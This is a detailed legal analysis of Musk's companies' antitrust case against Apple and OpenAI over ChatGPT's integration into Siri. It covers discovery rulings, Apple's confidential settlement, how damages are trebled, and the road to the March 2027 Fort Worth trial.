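In the same order of 13 May, Ray decided what Musk's companies could get from Apple. They wanted Apple to search the files of its chief executive, Tim Cook, and its head of software engineering, Craig Federighi. They said both men had made strategic decisions about the OpenAI deal. A company normally chooses whose files to search. To add a senior executive's files, the other side must show that the executive was a key decision-maker and probably has relevant evidence that nobody else has supplied.

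Ray found that Federighi met this standard because he had probably been central to the decision to build ChatGPT into Apple's software. The plaintiffs had not explained what Cook's files would add to Federighi's. In a separate dispute over testimony, Apple had asked the court in April to stop the plaintiffs from deposing Cook and another senior executive, Law360 noted.

Federighi's files may be the most important evidence the plaintiffs obtained, because they could show why Apple added no second chatbot. He might have written in an email that the OpenAI contract was the reason, but the reason might equally have been that he was busy rebuilding Siri or disliked Grok.

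The plaintiffs also asked for documents on Apple's agreement with Google, including how it came about and who else had competed for it, because OpenAI was using that agreement in its defence. Ray thought this too broad, but he ordered Apple to produce related documents that mention possible exclusivity clauses for the supplier of AI in its products. This narrower category is well chosen because, if Apple's staff considered whether the OpenAI contract allowed a deal with Google, their messages would show how Apple understood the contract before this question reached a jury. Apple had until 17 June to produce these documents and Federighi's.

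Musk's companies had less success getting evidence about smartphones. They asked Apple to search another employee's files for information on its iPhone plans, sales and market share. Ray refused to order the search, finding that the case was about putting OpenAI's software into Apple Intelligence and that competition between smartphones in general went far beyond it. This was a narrow view of the complaint, which still accused Apple of monopolising smartphones. The ruling left the plaintiffs with less evidence for their super-app theory.

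Ray gave the plaintiffs two smaller things: Apple's weekly reports on the integration, which it had to keep supplying until 31 July, and its rules on employees' use of AI. The plaintiffs also wanted all the documents behind those rules, because Apple had promoted ChatGPT as the safest chatbot while restricting its own staff's use of it. Ray saw no contradiction, reasoning that ChatGPT could be the safest product available and Apple could still think it wise to limit its use at work.

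In a separate motion, the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of having "persistently evaded" their requests for documents. The two sides resolved the substance of the motion before the hearing, so Ray never ruled on the accusation.

### Extra depositions

Later in May, the parties fought over depositions. The court had allowed Musk's companies extra ones, and Apple and OpenAI wanted more of their own. Brewer (2026) reported in *Apple, OpenAI Say X Is Refusing To Allow Some Depositions* that Apple and OpenAI had complained that X Corp. would not schedule the required number. X Corp. called their demand "opportunism at its most brazen", according to PYMNTS's *Musk Emails Take Center Stage in X's Antitrust Suit*.

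On 29 May the court ordered X Corp. to offer 20 employees for questioning, on the principle that what is "sauce for the goose is sauce for the gander" (Eslinger (2026), in *'Sauce For The Goose'*). The depositions let OpenAI's lawyers ask employees under oath what they had discussed on Signal. This partly made up for any vanished messages, though a witness's memory of a year-old conversation is a poor substitute for its text.

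### Requests to foreign companies

The plaintiffs also sought evidence from foreign companies that run super apps, presumably to support their theory about Apple's motives. An American court generally cannot order a foreign company that isn't a party to the case to hand over its files. It can send a request under the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty through which courts ask other countries' authorities to gather evidence. The treaty lets countries decline requests for documents before a trial, and many do.

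The US court approved the requests, but South Korea and Singapore refused them. In January 2026 South Korea declined to obtain documents from Kakao, which runs one of the country's main super apps, because it considered the request disproportionate and too broad. Requests to other countries were still pending in May, according to 9to5Mac's *Court grants Musk's bid to add Craig Federighi to Apple/OpenAI lawsuit*. Singapore had also turned xAI down by early June, according to MacTech's *Judge nixes Elon Musk's attempt to keep his emails out of discovery* (2026), which doesn't give Singapore's reasons.

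South Korea refused the request as too broad, so the refusal is not evidence against the super-app theory. But the plaintiffs have to support the theory with other sources, such as economists, public data and anything relevant in Apple's files.

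## How did Apple leave the case, and what does that change?

Apple settled with Musk's companies in September 2026, about six weeks after the exchange of evidence was due to end. The terms are confidential, and neither side has said whether the settlement included a payment. OpenAI now has to defend the iPhone deal alone. If it loses, it could owe three times the plaintiffs' entire loss, minus whatever Apple paid, and it would have no legal right to make Apple pay a share.

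### Four days in September

On Monday 14 September, X Corp. and SpaceXAI told the court that they had resolved their dispute with Apple. They asked Pittman to dismiss their claims against Apple "with prejudice", which means that they cannot bring them again. Apple did not oppose the request and Pittman granted it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI* (2026). The filing gave no reasons. Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026) noted that the filing did not say whether there was a settlement, but Pittman's later ruling made clear that there was one.

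OpenAI told the court the same day that it had not been involved in the agreement and did not know its terms. It had asked X Corp. for a copy because it thought the agreement would probably affect the claims and its own defence, The Business Times reported in *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI resolve antitrust lawsuit against Apple*. On Tuesday it filed an emergency motion. It argued that the terms might undermine the allegations it still faced, according to *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* (Clough, 2026).

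A defendant in OpenAI's position has good reasons to ask for the settlement terms. If Apple had agreed to put Grok into Siri, for example, the plaintiffs would have had less need for an injunction. If Apple had promised to supply helpful witnesses, OpenAI could have used that promise to question their testimony. Federal evidence rules bar either side from using a settlement to prove or disprove a claim, but allow it as evidence that a witness is biased.

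Pittman ordered Musk's companies and Apple to give him the agreement to read privately (Atkins, 2026, *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). On 17 September he refused to let OpenAI see it. According to TecnoAndroid's (2026) paraphrase, he wrote that courts hesitate to force the disclosure of confidential settlements, and that those that have done so found information relevant to a specific issue for summary judgment or trial. He found no such information in this agreement. He also cited the federal policy of encouraging settlements, which confidentiality serves (*OpenAI non potrà conoscere i dettagli dell'accordo segreto tra Apple e SpacexAI*, 2026). However, he gave OpenAI more time to prepare its motion for summary judgment.

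The ruling makes some terms unlikely, such as an admission by Apple that its contract with OpenAI was exclusive, which Pittman could hardly have called irrelevant. But OpenAI had to argue without ever having seen the agreement, and its lawyers might have found a use for a clause that meant little to the judge. If the plaintiffs won damages, the court would have to deduct any payment made under the agreement, so OpenAI could reasonably ask for the amount again after a verdict.

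### Why OpenAI could owe the whole loss

Settling with one member of an alleged conspiracy does not by itself release the others. In Zenith v. Hazeltine, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff releases only those it intends to release. Musk's companies told the court that they were not dropping any claims against OpenAI.

In *Baughman v. Cooper-Jarrett, Inc* (1975), for example, a plaintiff in a federal district court in Pennsylvania accused two freight companies of conspiring to blacklist him. He settled with Cooper-Jarrett and expressly kept his rights against the other company, Wilson Freight. A jury then found Wilson liable for $25,000, which the court trebled to $75,000. The judge had told jurors to count only losses from the date Wilson joined the conspiracy.

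Each member of an antitrust conspiracy is liable for all the harm the conspiracy causes, a rule known as joint and several liability. The US Department of Justice has explained that a plaintiff can therefore recover its entire damages from some participants and settle with others. If OpenAI unlawfully agreed with Apple to keep competitors out, it is liable for the whole resulting loss, even though Apple designed the integration and decided which chatbots to admit to Siri. The rule matters most for the claims that rest on an agreement, because the monopolisation claims already concern OpenAI's own conduct.

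If OpenAI had to pay damages, it could not recover a share from Apple. Lawyers call the right to recover such a share contribution, and the US Supreme Court unanimously refused to create one for antitrust cases in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981). A construction company that bought concrete from Texas Industries in New Orleans had accused it of fixing prices with unnamed competitors. During discovery Texas Industries learned which competitors the buyer suspected, and it asked the court to make them pay a share if it lost. The Fifth Circuit had turned it down in *Wilson Abraham Construction Corporation v. Texas Industries Inc*, and the Supreme Court agreed. The justices found nothing about contribution in the antitrust statutes. They thought Congress had chosen treble damages to punish wrongdoers, so it was unlikely to have wanted to reduce their liability.

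Critics of the rule usually object that one company may pay for harm that several caused, while a more culpable one settles cheaply. Supporters answer that a company will think harder before joining a conspiracy if it might have to pay the entire bill. The Supreme Court set out both arguments and left the choice to Congress. In testimony published in the Antitrust Modernization Commission's *Civil Remedies* (2005), a witness saw real merit in the case for reform but thought too little was known to risk weakening deterrence. The commission recommended a change in 2007, but Congress did not adopt it.

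The objection has some merit here, since Apple had more control than OpenAI over what appeared on the iPhone. But the rule applies only if OpenAI broke the law, and it does not make OpenAI responsible for decisions Apple made alone.

Co-defendants in large antitrust cases sometimes agree privately on how to divide a possible judgment. No such agreement between Apple and OpenAI has become public.

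### How a settlement reduces the damages

The plaintiffs cannot collect the same money twice, so the court would subtract Apple's payment from any award against OpenAI. The amount OpenAI would owe depends on whether the court subtracts the payment before or after trebling the loss. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held in *Sciambra v. Graham News Co* (1988) that courts must treble first, and Pittman has to follow that ruling.

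Joseph Sciambra distributed magazines in New Orleans and bought them from a wholesaler called ARA. Before ARA sold its local business to Graham, another wholesaler, it agreed to cut Sciambra off because Graham did not want to take on his contract. Sciambra sued both. Graham paid him $125,000 to settle and $40,000 for his business. ARA stayed in the case and lost by default after it repeatedly disobeyed orders to hand over evidence.

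The trial judge put the loss at $255,632, subtracted Graham's $165,000 and trebled the remainder. The Fifth Circuit held that he should have trebled the loss before subtracting. It also told him to recalculate the loss, because he had valued Sciambra's business as a going concern although Sciambra had sold it. The table uses his original figure only to show how the order of the two steps changes the result. The second row is an invented example for the Texas case.

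| Example | Loss | Settlement | Subtract first, then treble | Treble first, then subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sciambra, on the original loss figure | $255,632 | $165,000 | $271,896 | $601,896 |
| Invented figures for OpenAI | $1 billion | $0.3 billion | $2.1 billion | **$2.7 billion** |

If L is the loss and S is the settlement, the remaining defendant owes 3L − S under the Fifth Circuit's rule and 3(L − S) under the trial judge's method. The difference is always twice the settlement, or $600 million in the invented example.

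Under the Fifth Circuit's rule, the plaintiffs in that example would receive $0.3 billion from Apple and $2.7 billion from OpenAI, for a total of three times their loss. Under the other method they would receive $2.4 billion in all, because each dollar they accepted from Apple would reduce their award against OpenAI by three dollars. They would then have little reason to settle with one defendant before trial.

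A modest payment by Apple would therefore reduce what OpenAI might owe only slightly. A loss of $1 billion would be trebled to $3 billion, and Apple would have had to pay that full amount to cancel it. If Apple paid nothing, there would be no cash to deduct. If it gave the plaintiffs something else of value, such as better commercial terms, they and OpenAI might have to argue over what that was worth. The trial judge in Sciambra's case counted the $40,000 for the business as well as the payment for the release, so the label on a payment may not determine whether it is deducted.

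OpenAI would also have to pay the plaintiffs' reasonable legal fees, which federal antitrust law adds to a successful private plaintiff's damages. If OpenAI wins, it normally cannot recover its own fees under the same provision.

### Apple's documents and witnesses

Apple left the case after the main deadlines for producing evidence had passed. The settlement does not by itself take Federighi's files or the documents on exclusivity away from either side.

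Some of this evidence may be harder to show to a jury, though. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. A plaintiff can use a defendant's own statements against that defendant, so Musk's companies could have used Apple's internal emails against Apple. Those emails were never automatically admissible against OpenAI, but the jury would probably have heard them if both companies had been on trial. Now that Apple has left the case, the plaintiffs need another legal basis for admitting the emails.

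An email might be admissible under the hearsay exception for statements that conspirators make to advance their conspiracy. Pittman would first have to find it more likely than not that Apple and OpenAI were conspiring, and the email alone could not prove that. The exception for a person's state of mind may be more useful. If Federighi wrote at the time that he was leaving out other chatbots because of OpenAI, the email could be admitted to show his reason. The contract is easier to use because its words create legal obligations rather than report facts.

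Live testimony from Apple could also be harder to get. A federal court generally cannot make a witness from another state travel more than 100 miles to a trial, and Apple's senior managers work in California. That limit applied before the settlement too, but a company on trial usually brings its important people to defend it, and Apple no longer has that reason to send them. The parties can play recorded depositions instead, which helps a lawyer who got a good answer under oath but gives jurors less chance to judge the witness.

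The loss of Apple's witnesses may hurt OpenAI more than the plaintiffs. OpenAI says that Apple refused exclusivity, and an Apple negotiator could have confirmed this. OpenAI still has the contract and its own negotiators, but their testimony may be less persuasive because they work for the only company that would have to pay if the plaintiffs won.

### Apple's trade-secret suit

In July 2026, about two months before the settlement, Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). The two companies were then still defending the Texas case together.

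Apple's trade-secret allegations do not show whether the ChatGPT deal was exclusive. They concern whether a company wrongly acquired, used or disclosed confidential information, while the Texas jury would have to decide whether a distribution agreement harmed competition. The order of events also does not explain why Apple and Musk's companies settled. They have given no public reasons, and companies settle both strong and weak cases.

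Apple's suit against OpenAI could still affect how jurors see Apple's evidence. If an Apple employee gave testimony that hurt OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyers could point out that the witness's employer was suing their client. Testimony that helped OpenAI would be more persuasive for the same reason. Emails from 2024 are less open to this attack because Apple's staff wrote them long before the suit.

### The empty chair

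OpenAI can blame Apple in court with no Apple lawyer there to object, which trial lawyers call an "empty chair" defense. It can say that Apple wrote Siri's software, ran the App Store and chose when to add other chatbots.

OpenAI could have a good defence to the claim that it caused Grok's exclusion if it argues that Apple acted for its own reasons. If jurors believe that, the plaintiffs lose on that point. But persuading jurors that Apple was merely the worse offender would not help OpenAI. Each member of an antitrust conspiracy owes the full federal damages, so jurors could not reduce them by deciding that Apple was 80 percent to blame.

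With Apple gone, the plaintiffs can also describe its motives without correction from its lawyers, and OpenAI will have to defend decisions it says it did not make. While Apple was a defendant, it argued that "Choosing one partner first is not unlawful", as BNN Bloomberg reported. OpenAI can make the same argument, but it knows less than Apple about why Apple never added a second partner.

### What remains of the smartphone theory

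The two claims that accused only Apple of monopolising smartphones are over. The alleged conspiracy between Apple and OpenAI also covered smartphones, but that part has become difficult to prove. OpenAI's purchase of Jony Ive's hardware company suggests it would rather compete with Apple's devices than protect them.

Musk's companies could focus on chatbots without losing much. The jury would not have to consider a second market or a second argument about monopoly power, on which Judge Ray had already limited the companies' evidence. Their remaining difficulty would be finding another reason for Apple to have joined an exclusionary deal, because the super-app theory was their explanation for why Apple would want to hold Grok back.

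### An injunction that does not name Apple

The settlement probably weakens the plaintiffs' request for an injunction more than their claim for money. A federal injunction binds the parties, their employees and agents, and others who know of the order and work with them to break it. Pittman could forbid OpenAI to demand exclusivity or to enforce any term that keeps other chatbots out. Apple would be barred from knowingly helping OpenAI evade that order, but Pittman could not use it to make Apple put Grok into Siri.

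The Sciambra case shows why it matters which company a court can order to act. Early in that case, a judge ordered Graham to supply Sciambra with magazines, and Sciambra was back in business within days. The judge made no such order against ARA, because it had left the New Orleans magazine trade and had nothing to supply. Likewise, Apple is the company that can open Siri to a competitor on the iPhone.

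If the contract is as OpenAI describes it, an order against enforcing exclusivity would change little, since Apple is already free to add other chatbots. A wider order might stop OpenAI from accepting a privileged place on the iPhone unless Apple offered competitors the same. That could put some pressure on Apple, but Apple could respond by removing ChatGPT instead of adding Grok to Siri.

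## What will happen before and at the March trial?

Judge Pittman must first decide whether there will be a trial. By late November 2026 he had not ruled on the motion for summary judgment that OpenAI filed on 22 September. If any claims survive it, a jury in Fort Worth will hear them from 15 March 2027. Pittman has told both sides to expect three or four days, which is very little time for a case that depends heavily on economics.

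### What OpenAI has to show to avoid a trial

OpenAI can win its motion without disproving the companies' claims. The Supreme Court held in *Celotex v. Catrett* (1986) that a defendant may point to something the plaintiff must prove and say there is no evidence for it. The plaintiff then has to produce evidence, such as an email, sworn testimony or an expert's report, and can no longer rely on the allegations in the complaint.

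Musk's companies argued in their 21 October opposition, as Koenig reported, that a jury should decide whether the deal was exclusive and whether it foreclosed competition. They have a point on both. Judges are reluctant to decide from documents why Apple's managers acted as they did, and the measure of foreclosure depends on which users or prompts an economist counts. OpenAI also cannot win just by showing that the deal left part of the market open, because the plaintiffs need to prove only that it closed a substantial share.

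But the plaintiffs need evidence for their side of each dispute. OpenAI says their experts calculated no foreclosure share. If so, the only estimate is the one by OpenAI's expert, Catherine Tucker, and the plaintiffs would have to show that her method is unreliable or find other evidence that the share was large.

Two Supreme Court decisions give different guidance on how much evidence is enough. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese competitors of conspiring for two decades to sell at a loss in the United States and drive them out. The Court doubted that any company would lose money for so long in the hope of a monopoly that might never come. It said that plaintiffs whose theory makes little economic sense need more persuasive evidence than usual to reach a jury. OpenAI can ask what Apple stood to gain by keeping other chatbots out of Siri, especially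 after Apple had insisted on the right to let them in.

Six years later, in *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services*, the Court refused to let Kodak avoid a trial on economic theory alone. Kodak had restricted the supply of spare parts to independent repair firms. It argued that it could not overcharge for repairs, because customers would then buy another company's copiers. The justices found this plausible but not conclusive, because there was evidence that repair prices had risen and that switching was expensive for customers. Musk's companies will prefer this case, but their public record is thinnest on what happened to customers, and the repair firms had evidence of that.

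Pittman can grant the motion in whole or in part. If he found that OpenAI lacks monopoly power, the monopolisation claim would end, but the Section 1 claim could go to trial. If he found no evidence that the deal hurt competition, nearly the whole case would end, because the deal is the main thing OpenAI is accused of doing wrong. He could also remove X Corp.'s indirect losses or the conspiracy claim, which would leave the jury a smaller case and make a four-day trial more realistic.

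A complete win for OpenAI would let the plaintiffs appeal at once. OpenAI normally could not appeal a denial until after the trial.

### The fight over the experts

Each side may also ask Pittman to bar the other's experts from testifying, though neither is publicly known to have done so. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party offering an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method. The judge can admit the opinion without agreeing with its conclusion.

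OpenAI is likely to challenge the plaintiffs' damages expert. According to Infobae, OpenAI's motion describes the expert as arguing that, without the deal, Apple would have built Grok into Apple Intelligence. Grok would then have improved and turned X into a super app that could compete with the App Store. Within a year, that competition would have forced Apple to lower the 30 percent commission it has charged developers since 2008, and xAI would have earned more in 2025 and attracted more investment. OpenAI said this argument is as absurd as it sounds.

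That is an opponent's summary, and the full report may defend each step better, but the timetable is hard to believe. The ChatGPT integration launched in December 2024, so Grok would have had to improve, X become a serious alternative to the App Store, and Apple respond, all in time to affect xAI's revenue in 2025. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, has been fighting Apple in court over the App Store since 2020.

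The theory also depends on the smartphone part of the case, which shrank when Apple left. If the jury found that OpenAI conspired only over chatbots, jurors would need an estimate that excludes any gain from a lower App Store commission.

If the court excludes the damages expert, Musk's companies might be left without a claim for money. They could still seek an injunction, but a judge decides on those, so there might be nothing for a jury to decide. Musk's companies would find it harder to exclude Tucker, since she took her data and market definition from their own experts. They can still challenge her assumptions in front of the jury.

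### A trial of three or four days

The trial date has moved twice, from October 2026 to 11 January 2027 and then to Monday 15 March. Pittman signed the latest order on 17 November and also postponed every deadline before the trial by 60 days. According to Infobae, he wrote that the court had no choice and did not explain why. He also told each side to name one lead lawyer and one lead local lawyer to deal with the court. The trial will be short because the court's calendar is crowded.

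Other technology trials have taken much longer. Musk's trial against OpenAI in Oakland lasted three weeks, according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), even though only two claims were left and neither required defining a market. The trial in the FTC's case against Meta took six weeks.

A jury usually hears about six hours of evidence and argument a day, or about 24 hours in four days. If jury selection, opening and closing speeches and the judge's instructions take five of those hours, each side has less than ten. In a three-day trial, each would have about six and a half. Musk's companies have to prove a market, OpenAI's power in it, an exclusive arrangement, substantial foreclosure, harm to Grok, harm to X and the amount of damages. Even in a four-day trial, they would have little more than an hour for each subject, although OpenAI's cross-examination of their witnesses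 would normally count against OpenAI's time.

The limit probably helps OpenAI, which has to defeat only one necessary part of each claim and can make its best points quickly. A lawyer can read out the non-exclusivity clause in a minute, while an expert needs some time to explain the data feedback loop and longer to measure it.

The plaintiffs have one advantage in a short trial, though, because jurors can easily understand that ChatGPT was the only chatbot in Siri and that OpenAI had asked for exclusivity. If the economists confuse them, some jurors may rely on those facts instead, so OpenAI has reason to present its usage figures simply.

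Pittman can enforce a limit by giving each side a fixed number of hours. The Fifth Circuit allows this but warned in *Sims v. ANR Freight System* (1996) that a trial loses its purpose if restrictions prevent the jury from understanding the evidence. The losing side could argue on appeal that this happened, but it would need to identify important evidence that it had no time to present. Pittman could also allow more days once he knows which claims remain. To save time, the two sides could agree on undisputed facts, and Musk's companies could drop their weaker claims.

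### The lead lawyers

OpenAI chose Gary Bornstein, co-head of litigation at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore. He was Epic's lead lawyer in its case against Apple, and his colleague Lauren Moskowitz, who also represents OpenAI, works on that case too, according to the French financial site Boursorama. Gonzalez Rogers, who now has Musk's Oakland case, tried the Apple case without a jury and rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims in 2021, finding that Epic had not proved Apple was a monopolist. Bornstein also led Epic's case against Google, in which a San Francisco jury unanimously found for Epic in December 2023.

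He has therefore argued before a jury that a technology company used its deals to keep competitors out, and now has to argue the opposite. His experience with Apple's business will help him attack the plaintiffs' damages theory. He may have to be careful with the theory's last step, that competition would lower Apple's commission, because Epic argued the same. He can instead attack the earlier steps, especially the claim that a place in Siri would have made X a competitor to the App Store.

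OpenAI has also kept Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, whose lawyers William Savitt and Sarah Eddy won the Oakland trial for OpenAI in May. The Wachtell team in Texas includes Stephen DiPrima and Kevin Schwartz.

Musk's companies named John Hughes of Bartlit Beck, a firm known for trial work, to represent them. Boursorama reports that in 2018 he was lead lawyer for the group that sued Harvard over its use of race in admissions. That trial was largely a dispute between two economists who had modelled the same admissions data differently. The judge, sitting without a jury, preferred Harvard's economist, but the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023. Hughes works alongside Axinn Veltrop, an antitrust firm, and Stone Hilton, a Texas firm.

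The choices suggest that both sides are preparing seriously for a trial and expect a dispute over data. They reveal little about who is likely to win or whether the case will settle, because Pittman required each side to name someone, and companies with billions of dollars at stake hire experienced lawyers whatever they think of their chances.

### A settlement before the trial

The two sides can settle at any time, even while the jury is deliberating. In early December they signed the new contract that keeps OpenAI's models, including the newer GPT-6 models, in SpaceX's coding tool Grok Build. The Standard reported no financial terms and did not connect the contract with the Texas case. The contract shows that OpenAI and SpaceX can negotiate when both expect to profit, but it is harder to agree on paying to end a lawsuit.

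OpenAI could offer money, better commercial terms or an end to its counterclaims in Oakland, but it cannot offer Grok a place in Siri, which Apple controls. The mediation in Oakland gives the companies a chance to settle everything together, although Musk's personal claims and planned appeal would complicate such an agreement.

Pittman's ruling on the motion will probably affect the price of a settlement more than anything else before March. If he denies it, OpenAI would still face possible treble damages. If he removes most of the plaintiffs' claims, they would have less to bargain with.

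### How the trial would run

Lawyers and the judge would begin by choosing six to twelve jurors. Because Musk is so well known, they would want to find out which potential jurors already have strong feelings about him. The plaintiffs would then present their witnesses, OpenAI would present its own, and both sides would sum up.

Musk lives in Texas, so OpenAI can make him testify in Fort Worth even if his own lawyers don't call him. SMARTmania describes material that OpenAI could use to question him. At a hearing in May, the court asked where Musk's emails were if Apple's deal with OpenAI had cost his companies billions of dollars. Musk also signed the SpaceX share-sale document, which ranks Grok among the most advanced models in the world and doesn't mention the deal. His lawyers can answer that he often discusses business by phone or in person, and that a company need not list every grievance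 for investors. But jurors may expect a loss of billions to have left more written evidence.

After the plaintiffs' last witness, OpenAI will almost certainly ask Pittman to decide the case himself, arguing that no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs. Judges often postpone that decision until after the verdict, but OpenAI must make the request before the jury starts deliberating, or it cannot renew it later.

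The plaintiffs must prove that each part of a claim is more likely true than not, and the jury must be unanimous unless both sides agree to accept a verdict that isn't. If the jurors cannot agree, Pittman can declare a mistrial and start again with a new jury. Their verdict would bind him, unlike the advisory one in Oakland. Musk lost that case because he sued too late. His companies cannot lose this one for the same reason, because a plaintiff has four years to bring a federal antitrust claim and they sued less than 16 months after Apple and OpenAI signed their contract.

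The two sides usually propose a verdict form and the judge settles its wording. The table shows what one might contain.

| Possible question for the jury | Effect of a "no" |
|---|---|
| Are general-purpose AI chatbots in the United States a relevant market? | The chatbot claims fail |
| Was the deal exclusive, in its terms or in practice? | The Section 1 claim fails, and the others probably do too |
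| Did the deal substantially harm competition in that market? | The Section 1 claim fails, and the others are hard to sustain |
| Did OpenAI have monopoly power, and did it gain or keep that power through anticompetitive conduct? | The monopolisation claim fails |
| Did OpenAI try to monopolise the market, with the specific intent to do so and a dangerous probability of success? | The attempt claim fails |
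| Did Apple and OpenAI agree to create or protect a monopoly, with the specific intent to do so? | The conspiracy claim fails |
| Did the violation cause antitrust injury to xAI? To X Corp.? | That company receives no damages |
| How much did each company lose? | Not applicable |

The form would need a further question on whether the deal's benefits justified any harm to competition. OpenAI could easily answer the second question if it covered only the contract's terms, so the plaintiffs will want it to include the words "in practice".

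Jurors would determine the amount of the loss, and Pittman would then triple it. The Fifth Circuit held in *Pollock & Riley v. Pearl Brewing* (1974) that jurors should not be told about the tripling, since they might reduce the award to offset it.

### What an injunction could require

If the plaintiffs win, Pittman will decide separately whether to issue an injunction. He would have to accept the jury's factual findings, so a verdict that the deal harmed no one would leave him little basis for an injunction. The plaintiffs would also need to show a continuing threat of harm that money could not repair, which would be hard if Apple had opened Siri to other chatbots by then. Pittman would also weigh the public interest and the burden on OpenAI.

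Pittman could extend a ban on exclusivity with Apple to OpenAI's contracts with other phone makers if the evidence showed that OpenAI was likely to seek similar deals with them. He could also prohibit payments or discounts that reward a phone maker for excluding other chatbots. Finally, he could limit the length of OpenAI's distribution contracts, as Judge Mehta did when he limited Google's to one year.

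Mehta also made Google share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Musk's companies could ask for something similar if they convince the jury that lost prompts held Grok back. But users' prompts contain far more personal information than a list of popular searches, and OpenAI may not store prompts from Apple users without a linked account. Pittman would probably want strong proof of the data feedback loop before ordering OpenAI to give its users' conversations to a competitor.

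### After the verdict

If OpenAI won, Musk's companies could ask for a new trial, for example by arguing that Pittman gave the jury the wrong definition of exclusivity. They would have to show an error serious enough to have affected the result. Disagreeing with how jurors weighed the witnesses would rarely be enough.

If the plaintiffs won, OpenAI could again ask Pittman to rule in its favor despite the verdict, ask for a new trial, or argue that the award was too high. Pittman can offer the plaintiffs a choice between a smaller award and a new trial on damages. OpenAI could also ask him to postpone payment during an appeal, usually in return for a bond that guarantees the money.

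The losing side could then appeal to the Fifth Circuit, normally within 30 days of the final judgment or of the ruling on these requests. Its judges would not hear the witnesses again. They would uphold a finding of fact if a reasonable jury could have made it on the evidence, but would decide questions of law afresh, including whether Pittman used the right test for exclusive dealing. They could also review whether he should have admitted an expert's testimony. In *Weisgram v. Marley* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an appeals court may order judgment for the defendant if too little evidence remains once it excludes unreliable expert testimony. The Fifth Circuit could therefore overturn a damages award even if the plaintiffs' damages expert had persuaded Pittman and the jury.

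An appeal could easily last longer than the case up to that point. In the syringe case against Becton Dickinson, the Fifth Circuit threw out the antitrust award more than three years after the jury's 2013 verdict. If this case took as long after a verdict, the appeal would be decided in 2030.
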